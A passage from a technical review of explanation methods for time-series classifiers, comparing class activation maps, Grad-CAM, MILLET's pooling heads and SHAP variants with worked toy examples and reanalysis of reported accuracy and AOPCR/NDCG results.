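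- **A second output layer.** Oh and Noh (2025), in *Beyond Softmax*, copy the last layer and train the copy to answer a separate yes-or-no question for each class, so that a shift common to all classes no longer goes unnoticed. They then draw the map from the copy.

Oh and Noh tested their maps by showing a network only the highlighted part of a photograph and measuring how much confidence it lost. The average loss for CAM fell from 44% to 14% with a ResNet on pictures of birds, but rose from 31% to 44% with VGG-16, an older network, on pictures of cars. The copied layer also has no part in the prediction, so its map explains a different classifier that shares the same encoder. The difference map is safer for checking a particular diagnosis. A two-class network with one sigmoid output needs no correction, because its single score already measures the difference between the classes.

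Heat maps can mislead even when the numbers behind them are sound, because a common method sets negative values to zero and rescales each class's map to run from 0 to 100%. In the original toy network, this would turn both the 4 on A's map and the 1s on B's map into 100%. *CAPE* warns that maps rescaled this way are not comparable across classes.

### Other networks and several channels

CAM needs GAP directly before a linear last layer. Of the nine networks in the review by Ismail Fawaz and colleagues, only the FCN and ResNet met this condition. The map has only as many values as the encoder has output positions, so a network that halves the length of a series three times leaves one value for every eight time points. Wang and colleagues suggest stretching (upsampling) such a map to the length of the series, which lines it up with the curve but adds no detail. Zhou and colleagues removed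 layers from their image networks to get finer maps and found that these located objects better. Even in a full-length map, each value depends on many neighbouring measurements because the encoder mixes them.

Grad-CAM extends the method to networks with other last layers by using gradients in place of the class weights. For each feature i it averages, over time, the derivative of the class score with respect to that feature:

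$$\alpha_{i,c} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial z_{t,i}}$$

It then adds up the features at each time point with these weights and usually sets negative results to zero. The method needs one backward pass through the layers after the encoder. On a GAP network with a linear last layer, the derivative is the class weight divided by T at every time point, so Grad-CAM returns the ordinary map divided by T. Setting negative values to zero then removes the evidence against the class. In the toy series, it changes the ordinary map from 0, 4, 1, −1 to 0, 4, 1, 0, which averages 1.25 instead of the class score of 1.0.

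On other networks, averaging the gradients can lose much more. Suppose the last layer has weights of +1 for the first time point and −1 for the second, and the only feature has the values 3 and 1 at those points. The class score is 3 − 1 = 2. The average gradient is zero, so Grad-CAM gives a blank map. HiResCAM, which Setpal and Liu build on, multiplies each value by its own gradient and gets 3 and −1, which add up to the score. If the layers after the encoder are not linear, the gradients describe only the effect of small changes, and the products may not add up to the score.

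When a series has several channels, an ordinary class activation map still has only one value per time point, because the embeddings combine the channels. *Look Into the LITE in Deep Learning for Time Series Classification* (Ismail-Fawaz, Devanne and colleagues, 2024) uses CAM to study the decisions of a small network that judges from a patient's recorded body movements whether a rehabilitation exercise was correct. An ordinary map can show when a movement went wrong but not which joint was responsible. Similarly, it can't single out a lead in a twelve-lead ECG.

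dCAM, short for dimension-wise class activation map, was designed to fill this gap. It puts the channels in many different orders, computes a map for each order and combines the results into one value per channel and time point. This requires a network built for the rearranged input and one run of it for every order, so dCAM gives up most of CAM's advantage in cost.

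## MILLET: classifying each time point before averaging

MILLET (Multiple Instance Learning for Locally Explainable Time series classification) has a pooling head that scores every time point for every class, then averages those scores to reach a label. A class activation map (CAM) also scores every time point, but the network doesn't use those scores to reach its label. Early and colleagues presented MILLET at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2024. They tested it with FCN, ResNet and InceptionTime encoders. InceptionTime applies filters of several lengths in parallel.

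Previous studies had applied multiple instance learning (MIL) to particular kinds of series, such as intensive-care records and ship tracks. Early and colleagues wanted a design for any kind of series. The model had to treat each series as a bag of time points, score the classes at every time point as part of predicting the label, and respect the order of the time points, whereas classical MIL treats a bag as unordered.

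An ordinary convolutional classifier already produces one embedding per time point, and its filters depend on the order of the measurements. It lacks only the time-point predictions, so replacing its pooling head turns it into a MILLET model. The same change works on data without a time axis. *Interpretable Point Cloud Classification Using Multiple Instance Learning* (De Vries, Naidoo and colleagues, 2025) applies it to three-dimensional shapes made of points and uses the point scores to study how drugs change the shape of cancer cells.

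### Four pooling heads

MILLET offers four replacements for global average pooling (GAP). Three of them use a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that a small network computes for each time point:

$$a_t = \sigma\left(v \cdot \tanh(V z_t)\right)$$

The matrix V reduces the 128 numbers of an embedding to 8, and tanh maps each of these to a value between −1 and 1. The vector v combines them into a single number, which the sigmoid function σ maps to a value between 0 and 1. Both steps also add constants, which the formula leaves out. Many attention networks use softmax instead of a sigmoid, which makes the weights add up to 1 over the whole series. Early and colleagues chose the sigmoid because a series can be very long. With 1,008 time points, softmax weights would average less than 0.001.

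The heads differ in where they apply the gate:

| Head | Class score $S_c$ | Explanation at time point t |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | $w_c \cdot \left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_t a_t z_t\right) + b_c$ | $a_t$ |
| Instance | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \left(w_c \cdot z_t + b_c\right)$ | $w_c \cdot z_t + b_c$ |
| Additive | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \left(w_c \cdot (a_t z_t) + b_c\right)$ | $a_t\left(w_c \cdot (a_t z_t) + b_c\right)$ |
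| Conjunctive | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t a_t\left(w_c \cdot z_t + b_c\right)$ | $a_t\left(w_c \cdot z_t + b_c\right)$ |

Early and colleagues took the attention, instance and additive heads from earlier MIL research and designed the conjunctive head themselves. It is called conjunctive because a time point gets a large score only if the gate value and the classifier's output there are both large.

Suppose the gates for the toy series are 0.1, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, and both biases are zero.

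| | Time point 1 | Time point 2 | Time point 3 | Time point 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.425 |
| Class A before the gate | 0 | 4 | 1 | −1 | 1.0 |
| Class A after the gate | 0 | 3.6 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.975 |
| Class B before the gate | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B after the gate | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.15 |

The class score for A is the average of its gated scores, 0.975, which the gate hardly changes. But the gate nearly closes at time point 1, which held half of the evidence for B, so the score for B drops from 0.5 to 0.15. The probability of A rises from 62% to about 70%.

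Because the gate is never negative, it can weaken evidence for a class but can't turn it into evidence against that class. The same gate applies to every class, which Rehman and Mondal consider a weakness. Single-class maps also remain ambiguous with the gate, so the safest explanation of "A rather than B" is still the difference between the two rows, here −0.1, 3.6, 0 and −0.2.

### How much the heads differ

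Early and colleagues expected conjunctive pooling to be more robust than additive pooling because its gate and classifier both work on the original embeddings. In additive pooling, the gate alters the embeddings before the classifier receives them, and the classifier may come to rely on the alteration.

All four heads have a linear classifier, however, and a linear classifier gives the same result whether the gate multiplies its input or its output. The class score of the additive head is therefore

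$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\left(w_c \cdot (a_t z_t) + b_c\right) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} a_t\,(w_c \cdot z_t) + b_c$$

and the attention head has exactly the same class score, for the reason that made GAP and instance pooling equivalent. The conjunctive head differs only in its last term, where the average gate $\bar{a}$ multiplies the bias:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} a_t\left(w_c \cdot z_t + b_c\right) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} a_t\,(w_c \cdot z_t) + \bar{a}\,b_c$$

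In the toy series, where the biases are zero, all three gated heads give A a score of 0.975. If A had a bias of 2, the attention and additive heads would give 2.975, and the conjunctive head would give 0.975 + 0.425 × 2 = 1.825. This difference seems unlikely to make the conjunctive head much more robust.

The explanations differ more than the predictions. Early and colleagues multiply the additive head's time-point predictions by the gate again, although the gate has already scaled the embeddings. For class A in the toy series, this gives 0, 3.24, 0.25 and −0.04, which average about 0.86, while the class score is 0.975. The conjunctive explanation does average to the class score, which is a better argument for that head than the one about robustness.

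### Positions, padding and dropout

MILLET also makes three changes outside the pooling formula. The first adds a positional encoding to each embedding after the encoder, so that the head can tell early time points from late ones. The encoding $p_t$ consists of 128 sine and cosine values with wavelengths from a few time points to many thousands:

$$p_{t,2i} = \sin\left(\frac{t}{10000^{2i/128}}\right), \qquad p_{t,2i+1} = \cos\left(\frac{t}{10000^{2i/128}}\right)$$

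Early and colleagues point out that GAP would lose this information by averaging. Instance pooling loses it too. Its class score becomes

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\left(w_c \cdot (z_t + p_t) + b_c\right) = w_c \cdot \bar{z} + \left(w_c \cdot \bar{p} + b_c\right)$$

where $\bar{z}$ and $\bar{p}$ are averages over time. If all series have the same length, $\bar{p}$ is the same for all of them, so the encoding only shifts the bias. It does change the explanation, because each time-point score now includes $w_c \cdot p_t$. This part traces the same curve for every series, whatever the measurements are.

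In the other heads, the encoding passes through the tanh and the sigmoid of the gate, so the gate can open at particular times. This could help on GunPoint, where the actor raises the hand at about the same time in every recording. It should help little on WebTraffic, where the signatures occur at random times.

The second change is replicate padding, which repeats the first and last values of the series beyond its ends. A filter centred on the first time point needs values from before the series began, and convolutional networks usually use zeros there. If a series starts with 5, 5, 5, a moving average over three positions then begins with (0 + 5 + 5)/3 = 3.3, as if the curve had just risen. Early and colleagues found that such false signals drew the explanations towards the start and end of the series. With replicate padding, the first average is 5, which is correct.

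The third change is dropout, which sets a random tenth of the embedding values to zero at each training step. It makes the head less likely to overfit, that is, to memorise details of the training data.

Early and colleagues added the changes one at a time to an InceptionTime network to see what each contributes. The table shows averages over three UCR data sets (BeetleFly, Lightning7 and FaceAll). Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for each class.

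| Model | Balanced accuracy | AOPCR |
|---|---|---|
| GAP | 0.867 | 1.586 |
| + conjunctive pooling | 0.875 | 1.369 |
| + positional encoding | 0.881 | 0.840 |
| + replicate padding | 0.903 | 2.064 |
| + dropout | 0.913 | 3.164 |
| + ensemble of five networks | 0.929 | 2.854 |

The new head accounts for about a seventh of the total gain in accuracy, and the explanations scored worse after it was added. Padding helped most, but almost all of the improvement was on FaceAll, where balanced accuracy rose from 0.911 to 0.967 and AOPCR from 0.633 to 4.023. Positional encoding raised balanced accuracy by 0.030 on BeetleFly and lowered it slightly on the other two data sets. BeetleFly has only 20 test series, so a gain of 0.030 is less than one more series classified correctly.

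These were the three data sets on which MILLET had gained the most balanced accuracy, so each step probably adds less on other data sets. Early and colleagues acknowledge that the order of the steps also affects how much each one seems to add. They leave open whether padding and dropout would also improve the explanations of GAP networks. This matters for the comparison with CAM because they apply CAM to the original GAP networks.

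### Accuracy

The original InceptionTime is an ensemble of five networks that have the same architecture but start from different random weights, and it averages their outputs. To keep the comparison fair, Early and colleagues built such an ensemble for every combination of encoder and head. They trained all networks for 1,500 epochs (passes through the training data) with the same settings for all data sets. The table shows the average accuracy on 85 UCR archive data sets.

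| Head | FCN | ResNet | InceptionTime | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAP | 0.828 | 0.843 | 0.853 | 0.841 |
| Attention | 0.781 | 0.846 | 0.855 | 0.827 |
| Instance | 0.829 | 0.842 | 0.855 | 0.842 |
| Additive | 0.835 | 0.845 | 0.855 | 0.845 |
| Conjunctive | 0.838 | 0.845 | 0.856 | 0.846 |

Conjunctive pooling is the most accurate head on average, but it leads GAP by only 0.005, and Early and colleagues give both averages a margin of ±0.009. With InceptionTime, conjunctive pooling was at least as accurate as GAP on 48 of the 85 data sets. It tended to do worse than GAP on data sets with few training series and better on those with many. Its average loss was slightly higher (1.085 against 1.078). The results support the claim that time-point scores do not reduce accuracy, but they are weak evidence that the scores improve it.

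MILLET's Conjunctive InceptionTime was also about as accurate as the strongest methods of other kinds. Its accuracy was 0.856, compared with 0.860 for HIVE-COTE 2, the successor to the large combination of classifiers, and 0.857 for a combination of Hydra and the related method MultiRocket. Its balanced accuracy was slightly higher than theirs, at 0.834 compared with 0.830 for HIVE-COTE 2 and 0.831 for the Hydra combination.

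Instance pooling and GAP differ by at most 0.002, as expected, since they produce the same class scores. The attention and additive heads also produce the same class scores as each other. Their results match with ResNet and InceptionTime, but with the FCN the attention head is 0.054 behind. The formulas cannot explain this gap, so it probably comes from how those particular networks trained.

Early and colleagues report that MILLET raised average accuracy on WebTraffic from 0.850 to 0.874 with the attention head, whose explanation is the same for every class, and to 0.869 with the conjunctive head. The most accurate models were InceptionTime with the additive or the conjunctive head, both at 0.940. InceptionTime with GAP reached 0.934, or three fewer correct answers on the 500 test series. Accuracy improved most with the FCN, from 0.756 with GAP to 0.818 with the conjunctive head.

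The gate adds 1,041 parameters to a model, 128 × 8 + 8 in its first layer and 8 + 1 in its second. This increases the size of the FCN by 0.4% and of ResNet and InceptionTime by 0.2%.

### Explanations compared with CAM

Early and colleagues compared MILLET's explanations with CAM on WebTraffic, where they could use both AOPCR and NDCG@n. Their main result pairs CAM with the best MILLET head for each encoder:

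| Encoder | CAM, AOPCR | Best MILLET head, AOPCR | CAM, NDCG@n | Best MILLET head, NDCG@n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 12.780 | 14.522 (additive) | 0.532 | 0.540 (instance) |
| ResNet | 20.995 | 24.880 (additive) | 0.582 | 0.591 (conjunctive) |
| InceptionTime | 12.470 | 13.192 (instance) | 0.707 | 0.704 (instance) |
| Average | 15.415 | 17.531 | 0.607 | 0.612 |

MILLET wins five of the six comparisons, but its best head varies between comparisons. With the FCN, the additive head is best on AOPCR and the instance-based head is best on NDCG@n, but a deployed model can use only one of them. Choosing the best head after seeing the test results also inflates MILLET's scores, because the highest of several noisy results is likely to be high partly by chance, whereas CAM had only one attempt per encoder.

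In the re-runs by Rehman and Mondal, NDCG@n had a standard deviation of about 0.013 between runs of the same MILLET network. If three equally good heads varied that much, the best of them would score about 0.011 too high on average, about twice MILLET's lead of 0.005. Ensembles probably vary less than single networks, so the inflation may be smaller, but it could still account for the whole lead in NDCG@n.

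MILLET's lead over CAM is smaller when all encoders use the same pooling head. Instance pooling averages 16.374 on AOPCR and 0.609 on NDCG@n, slightly better than CAM on both, although its head is equivalent to GAP. Additive pooling averages 16.559 and 0.602, better than CAM on AOPCR but worse on NDCG@n.

Early and colleagues recommend the conjunctive head when accuracy matters more than computation. With InceptionTime, the best encoder, its explanations scored slightly lower than CAM's on both AOPCR (11.100 against 12.470) and NDCG@n (0.694 against 0.707). Conjunctive InceptionTime was the most accurate model on WebTraffic, with three more correct answers in 500 than the plain GAP network.

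The AOPCR values are also hard to compare because CAM explains the GAP networks while MILLET explains its own networks, whose class scores may be on a different scale. ResNet seems to have the largest scale and accounts for more than 60% of MILLET's lead in average AOPCR. AOPCR is a poor basis for comparing explanations across networks. For example, CAM has a much higher AOPCR with ResNet than with InceptionTime (20.995 against 12.470), although it locates the signatures less well with ResNet (0.582 against 0.707).

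### The UCR archive

The UCR data sets have no labels for individual time points, so AOPCR is the only measure available for them. With ensembles, the averages over the 85 data sets were as follows.

| Explanation | FCN | ResNet | InceptionTime | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 6.534 | 6.445 | 4.144 | 5.707 |
| Instance | 6.925 | 5.903 | 3.973 | 5.600 |
| Additive | 6.298 | 5.871 | 5.083 | 5.751 |
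| Conjunctive | 6.498 | 6.006 | 4.764 | 5.756 |

The conjunctive head beats CAM by 0.049 on average. This lead comes entirely from InceptionTime, as CAM is slightly ahead with the FCN and clearly ahead with ResNet. Choosing the best head for each encoder raises MILLET's average to 6.004, which Early and colleagues compare with CAM's 5.707 in their main text.

MILLET compares better with CAM when each network is used alone. The average AOPCR of single networks was 5.417 for CAM, 5.784 for conjunctive pooling and 5.977 for additive pooling. Conjunctive pooling also beat CAM with ResNet, 6.438 to 6.341. Combining five networks lowered the ResNet results of the instance, additive and conjunctive heads by roughly 0.4 to 0.7, but raised CAM's. Early and colleagues describe this drop but do not find its cause. For ensembles in general, they suggest that one explanation has to cover the decisions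 of five networks.

The MILLET paper also infers a trade-off between accuracy and explanation quality from the UCR results, because the more complex encoders are more accurate but have a lower AOPCR. This inference is unreliable because the scale of AOPCR differs between encoders. On WebTraffic, by contrast, the most complex encoder, InceptionTime, is the most accurate, and its explanations also locate the signatures best, as measured by NDCG@n.

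### Are the explanations sparse?

Early and colleagues attribute CAM's better NDCG@n with InceptionTime to how sparse MILLET's explanations are. For Cutoff series, for example, the explanations largely skip the middle of the window. If Early and colleagues are right, MILLET should beat CAM on AOPCR wherever it loses to CAM on NDCG@n.

The instance head with InceptionTime fits this account, since it scores higher than CAM on AOPCR and slightly lower on NDCG@n. Sparsity alone cannot explain why the additive and conjunctive heads score lower than CAM on both measures.

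The Spikes class has the opposite problem, because the model's explanation marks too much of the series. Each spike changes a single time point, and a series of 1,008 time points has about ten spikes. The explanation highlights a region around each spike, so neighbouring time points take some of the top ten ranks. This lowers NDCG@n even though the explanation points to the right places.

### What the 2026 re-runs support

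Rehman and Mondal trained conjunctive InceptionTime twice on WebTraffic with the original recipe and reached an accuracy of 0.918, close to the published average of 0.924 for single networks. Of the two measures of explanation quality, AOPCR was also close to the published value (12.060 against 12.768), while NDCG@n was lower (0.643 against 0.674). MILLET's accuracy on WebTraffic is therefore reproducible, but its explanations may be somewhat worse than first reported.

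On the UCR archive, Rehman and Mondal obtained an average accuracy of 0.827 for single networks, compared with the published 0.845. They used the released model code but trained for at most 400 epochs, which may explain part of the gap. The gap is more than three times as large as the advantage of conjunctive pooling over GAP, which suggests that how a network is trained matters more than the choice of head. All the baseline networks they retrained have a conjunctive head, so the re-runs do not test whether MILLET is more accurate than GAP or explains its decisions better than CAM.

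### Reading the scores

Early and colleagues illustrate what a user can learn from MILLET's explanations with examples, including one from LargeKitchenAppliances, a UCR data set in which the classifier has to recognise a washing machine, a tumble dryer or a dishwasher from its electricity use. The scores suggest that the model associates long periods just above zero with the washing machine, spikes above five with the tumble dryer, and long periods just below five with the dishwasher. One washing-machine series also contains short spikes above five, and MILLET marks them as evidence against "washing machine", which unsigned scores could not show.

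The scores also helped diagnose mistakes. On WebTraffic, conjunctive InceptionTime classified 86% to 100% of the series correctly in nine of the ten classes, but only 76% in the Peak class. It assigned most of the missed Peak series to the normal class. In some of these, the scores for Peak were positive at the correct place, so the model had detected the bump but still given the wrong label. In another, the planted bump was very small and lay next to an ordinary evening peak.

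Averaging can make a model choose the wrong class because weak scores along most of the series can outweigh strong evidence in a short stretch. Suppose the bump covers 36 time points, each with a gated score of 5 for Peak, and all other scores for Peak are zero. The class score for Peak is then 36 × 5 / 1,008, or about 0.18. If the other 972 time points each have a score of just 0.2 for the normal class, that class gets about 0.19 and wins.

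Early and colleagues knew which answers were wrong and which class to look at. A user who receives the label "normal" doesn't, and would have to check the scores for the other nine classes to notice the bump. Checking them is still practical, because MILLET already computes the scores for all classes, and a program could flag any series with a cluster of high scores for a class MILLET didn't predict.

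The weakness on Peak series may be specific to the networks that Early and colleagues trained. When Rehman and Mondal repeated the training with the original recipe, Flip was the hardest class, with 72% accuracy.

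## SHAP applied to the same classifiers

Early and colleagues also included SHAP in their comparison on WebTraffic. SHAP needs no embeddings or special pooling head, so it works with classifiers that class activation maps (CAM) and MILLET cannot explain. In *timeXplain* (2020), Mujkanovic, Doskoč and colleagues used SHAP on two GunPoint classifiers that are not neural networks. For the same gun-draw series, one classifier relied mostly on the absence of a dip where the actor lowers the arm, and the other mostly on the draw itself.

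### The Shapley value

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. For a classifier, the players are the time points and the winnings are the class score. Let $v(C)$ be the class score when only the time points in a set C, called a coalition, are present. The Shapley value of time point t is

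$$\phi_t = \sum_{C \subseteq \{1,\dots,T\}\setminus\{t\}} \frac{|C|!\,(T-|C|-1)!}{T!}\left[v(C\cup\{t\}) - v(C)\right]$$

If the time points join the series one by one in a random order, the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of C join before t, and the bracket is the change in the class score when t joins. The Shapley value is the average of this change over all orders. The Shapley values of all time points add up to the class score of the full series minus the score with every time point absent.

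An exact calculation needs the class score of every coalition, which takes $2^T$ runs of the model. That is 16 runs for the toy series with four time points. A heartbeat from ECG200 has 96 time points, so it takes about 8 × 10²⁸ runs, or 2.5 × 10¹⁵ years at a million runs per second.

### Replacing the absent time points

Most classifiers cannot process a series with gaps, so SHAP replaces the absent time points with values from a background series. Mujkanovic and colleagues describe six options:

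- zeros
- the average of the data at that time point
- the average over all time points
- random noise around either of these averages (two options)
- the values of another real series

Replacing the left-out time points with values from another real series gives the model realistic input, but the explanation then describes how the two series differ. If they are similar, the explanation shows almost nothing. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore average over several real series.

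The background matters because SHAP explains the difference between a class's score for the series and its score for the background. If both scores are the same, the SHAP values add up to zero, however confident the model is. Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2025), in *TSHAP*, found that a background of zeros is often not neutral. They trained ROCKET, a fast convolutional classifier, on 49 two-class data sets and ran it on a series of zeros. For 42 of the data sets, it gave one class a probability above 95%.

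### Estimating the values with fewer runs

Shapley value sampling follows the definition directly. It puts the time points in a random order, starts with the background series, and replaces its values with the real measurements one at a time, recording each change in the class score. One order gives a rough estimate for every time point and takes T + 1 runs of the classifier, or 1,009 for a WebTraffic series. Averaging over more orders makes the estimates more accurate.

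KernelSHAP, also by Lundberg and Lee, estimates all the values at once by regression. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the formula, which in the notation for time series is

$$\min_{\phi_0,\dots,\phi_T}\ \sum_{C}\pi(C)\left(v(C)-\phi_0-\sum_{t\in C}\phi_t\right)^2, \qquad \pi(C)=\frac{T-1}{\binom{T}{|C|}\,|C|\,(T-|C|)}$$

The regression assigns each time point a number so that the numbers in each coalition add up as closely as possible to that coalition's class score. Lundberg and Lee proved that the solution equals the Shapley values when the regression uses all $2^T$ coalitions. With a sample of coalitions, the solution is an estimate. The weight π is largest for very small and very large coalitions. For four time points, it is 0.25 for coalitions of one or three and 0.125 for coalitions of two. The weight is infinite for the empty and full coalitions, so KernelSHAP requires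 the solution to match their class scores exactly.

As in the deletion tests, replacing time points can produce unrealistic series. If every other measurement of a heartbeat comes from the background data, the result is a jagged curve that no heart produces, and SHAP computes its values from the model's outputs on such curves.

Some methods estimate SHAP values faster for neural networks by using the network's internal structure. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) lists DeepSHAP as one of them. DeepSHAP passes the difference between the series and the background backwards through the layers, while GradientSHAP averages the model's gradients at random points between the series and the background. Both need relatively few passes through the network, even for a long series, but they are only approximate when the layers are not linear. Neither works with classifiers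 that have no gradients, so Serramazza and colleagues could not use them on Hydra. The MILLET comparison includes neither method.

### When SHAP returns the built-in scores

In one simple case, SHAP and the built-in explanation are identical. Suppose that the score $s_{t,c}$ of each time point depends only on the measurement at t, and that a replaced measurement scores 0. The class score of a coalition is then

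$$v(C) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{u\in C}s_{u,c}$$

Adding time point t changes this by $s_{t,c}/T$, whichever other time points are present. The Shapley value is an average of these changes, which are all equal, so $\phi_t = s_{t,c}/T$. For class A in the toy series, SHAP returns 0, 1, 0.25 and −0.25. These are the same contributions as in the table of scores, but SHAP takes 16 runs to compute them.

If a replaced measurement scores $r_t$ instead of 0, the SHAP value is $(s_{t,c}-r_t)/T$. With a score of 1 for every replaced measurement, the SHAP values are −0.25, 0.75, 0 and −0.5. They add up to zero because the background has the same class score as the series.

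Many SHAP implementations explain the class probability instead of the class score. In the toy series, where replaced points score 0 for both classes, the probability of class A is 50% for the background and 62% for the series. The SHAP values for the four time points are −5.8, 23.9, 0 and −5.8 percentage points. Time point 3 gets zero because it supports A and B equally. SHAP on probabilities therefore avoids the ambiguity of single-class maps.

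*Model Agnostic Interpretability for Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) reports tests of mi-Net, a network that classifies each item in a bag before pooling the results. mi-Net's built-in explanations scored 0.050, and two versions of SHAP scored almost the same, at 0.049 and 0.050.

A convolutional encoder breaks the first condition. Suppose a filter adds the current measurement to the previous one, subtracts 3 and replaces negative results with zero. For the measurements 2 and 2, padded with a zero at the start, the scores are 0 and 1, so the class score is 0.5 and the built-in explanation credits only time point 2. SHAP with a background of zeros gives each measurement 0.25, because neither activates the filter alone. Both explanations are correct, because the built-in one credits positions in the encoder's output and SHAP credits the input measurements.

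When the two differ for a real network, the cause may be mixing in the encoder, the replacement value or too few runs.

### SHAP in the MILLET comparison

Early and colleagues ran SHAP with 500 random coalitions per series. The table shows SHAP's results on WebTraffic with instance pooling, the head with which it did best on average. The CAM values are the same as in the comparison with MILLET.

| Encoder | SHAP, AOPCR | CAM, AOPCR | SHAP, NDCG@n | CAM, NDCG@n |
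|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 1.977 | 12.780 | 0.283 | 0.532 |
| ResNet | −0.035 | 20.995 | 0.257 | 0.582 |
| InceptionTime | −4.020 | 12.470 | 0.259 | 0.707 |
| Average | −0.692 | 15.415 | 0.266 | 0.607 |

SHAP did far worse than CAM in every comparison. It still scored above the roughly 0.14 NDCG@n expected from a random ranking, averaged over the nine signature classes, so the SHAP values contained some information about where the signatures were. On LargeKitchenAppliances, Early and colleagues also found the SHAP explanations very noisy.

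The main reason is the small number of runs. For a WebTraffic series, 500 coalitions cannot determine 1,008 unknown values. In the toy series, suppose SHAP runs only the coalitions {1, 2} and {1, 2, 3}, plus the empty and the full series. The class scores are 1, 1.25, 0 and 1, in that order, so time points 3 and 4 must have the values 0.25 and −0.25. Time points 1 and 2 never appear separately, so only their sum is known. The correct values, 0 and 1, fit these scores no better than 1 and 0 or 5 and −4. Extra assumptions, such as that most time points have no effect, can narrow the choice but may be wrong.

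Early and colleagues considered guided sampling, which starts with the coalitions that have the largest weights. These are the 1,008 coalitions with a single time point and the 1,008 with all time points but one, so guided sampling would have taken 2,016 runs per series. Early and colleagues decided that this was too much computation and used 500 runs, so their test doesn't show how good the explanations would be with many more.

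Too few runs may not fully explain SHAP's low scores, however. A ranking that was pure noise would have an AOPCR of about 0, but SHAP scored between −4.0 and −6.0 for all four heads on InceptionTime, so something systematic must have pushed it below chance. The size of the coalitions is one possible cause. If every subset is equally likely, nearly all coalitions contain between 450 and 560 of the 1,008 time points. SHAP then measures a time point's effect in a series with about half its measurements missing, while AOPCR starts by deleting 5% of an intact one. If this is the cause, more random coalitions of the same size would not help much, but guided sampling might.

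### What an explanation costs

Early and colleagues measured running times for InceptionTime on Fish, a UCR data set with 463 time points per series and seven classes. A prediction took 7.50 milliseconds with global average pooling (GAP) and 8.05 milliseconds with conjunctive pooling, including the time to produce the built-in explanation. One SHAP explanation of the conjunctive model took 6.51 seconds, over 800 times as long as the conjunctive prediction. If the 500 model runs were done one after another, they took about 4 seconds, and the rest of the time presumably went into preparing the coalitions and solving the regression.

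The gap would widen with longer series. Guided sampling needs at least 10,000 runs for one lead of a PTB-XL recording, which has 5,000 time points. These runs would take 80 seconds at the speed measured on the much shorter Fish series.

SHAP is also slow on series with several channels. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Classification* (2023), SHAP took 24 hours on a data set of military press exercises, compared with 15 minutes for dCAM, the version of CAM that scores each channel. SHAP's explanations were better, scoring 1.00 against 0.33 for dCAM and 0.07 for a random explanation. On another data set, SHAP took about seven hours but scored only slightly higher than a random explanation, which scored 0.99.

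### Grouping time points

The usual way to reduce the number of classifier runs is to treat each segment of the series as a single feature. With ten segments, an exact calculation takes only 1,024 runs, and Shapley value sampling takes 11 runs per ordering of the segments. A sample of 500 coalitions is far more than needed to estimate the ten values.

Segmenting the series makes the explanation coarser. Ten equal segments of a WebTraffic series cover about 101 time points each, or 17 hours, while the shortest signatures last six hours, or 36 time points. Suppose such a signature lies inside one segment and SHAP correctly gives that segment the highest value. All 101 time points in the segment share that value, so on average only 36% of the 36 top-ranked points belong to the signature, and NDCG@n is about 0.36. The loss is much smaller for the longest signatures, which cover 288 time points.

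Early and colleagues left out TimeSHAP and WindowSHAP, two versions of SHAP that group time points, because neither scores single time points. This fit their aim, but most researchers group time points when they apply SHAP to time series, so the comparison tested a version that few people would choose for a series of 1,008 time points.

TimeSHAP, an extension of KernelSHAP for recurrent networks, scores channels and time steps separately and prunes the distant past on the assumption that recent data matter more (Le Nguyen and Ifrim). That assumption may suit bank transactions, but in WebTraffic a signature is as likely to occur early as late. WindowSHAP has three versions. One cuts the series into equal segments, another slides a window along it, and the third keeps splitting it until a stopping rule applies.

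Le Nguyen and Ifrim's own method, TSHAP, reduces the game to two players, a window w and the rest of the series. With $\bar{x}$ as the background, the exact Shapley value of the window is

$$\phi(w) = \frac{1}{2}\left[f(x) - f(\bar{x}_w, x_{\bar{w}}) + f(x_w, \bar{x}_{\bar{w}}) - f(\bar{x})\right]$$

Here $x_w$ is the part of the series inside the window and $x_{\bar{w}}$ is the rest. Two of the four terms are the same for every window, so each additional window takes only two runs. With a window of 10% of the series and a step of five time points, a WebTraffic series would need about 370 runs. TSHAP then divides each window's value by the window's length and, for each time point, averages the results over all windows that contain it.

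The averaging blurs the explanation. In the toy series, with windows of two time points and replaced points scoring 0, TSHAP returns 0.5, 0.56, 0.31 and 0 instead of 0, 1, 0.25 and −0.25. Time point 1 contributed nothing but gets nearly as much credit as time point 2, and the evidence against A disappears. The calculation is exact for each window but not for the whole series, so the values add up to about 1.4 instead of the class score of 1.0.

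On synthetic data, TSHAP found 97.5% of the important time points, but only 48.6% of the points it marked were important. A second version merges neighbouring windows with high values into one region and scores the region as a whole. This version found only 78.0% of the important points, but 95.2% of the points it marked were important.

Le Nguyen and Ifrim also tested their method on five UCR data sets with MiniROCKET, a faster relative of ROCKET. They overwrote the 10% of time points that most supported a class and the 10% that most opposed it, then compared the resulting probabilities to get a score, where higher is better.

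| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| TSHAP, sliding window | 0.213 |
| WindowSHAP, sliding window | 0.194 |
| WindowSHAP, equal segments | 0.153 |
| Feature ablation, ten segments | 0.123 |
| Shapley value sampling, ten segments | 0.091 |
| Random | 0.027 |

Feature ablation replaces each segment once and records the drop in the output. TSHAP took about 7 minutes in total, while WindowSHAP with equal segments took more than 5 hours. The ranking is not very reliable, because a random explanation beat TSHAP on Wine, one of the five data sets (0.154 against 0.059). The test also replaces time points with zeros, and Le Nguyen and Ifrim had just shown that zeros are themselves evidence for a class in most of their models.

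### Where to cut the series

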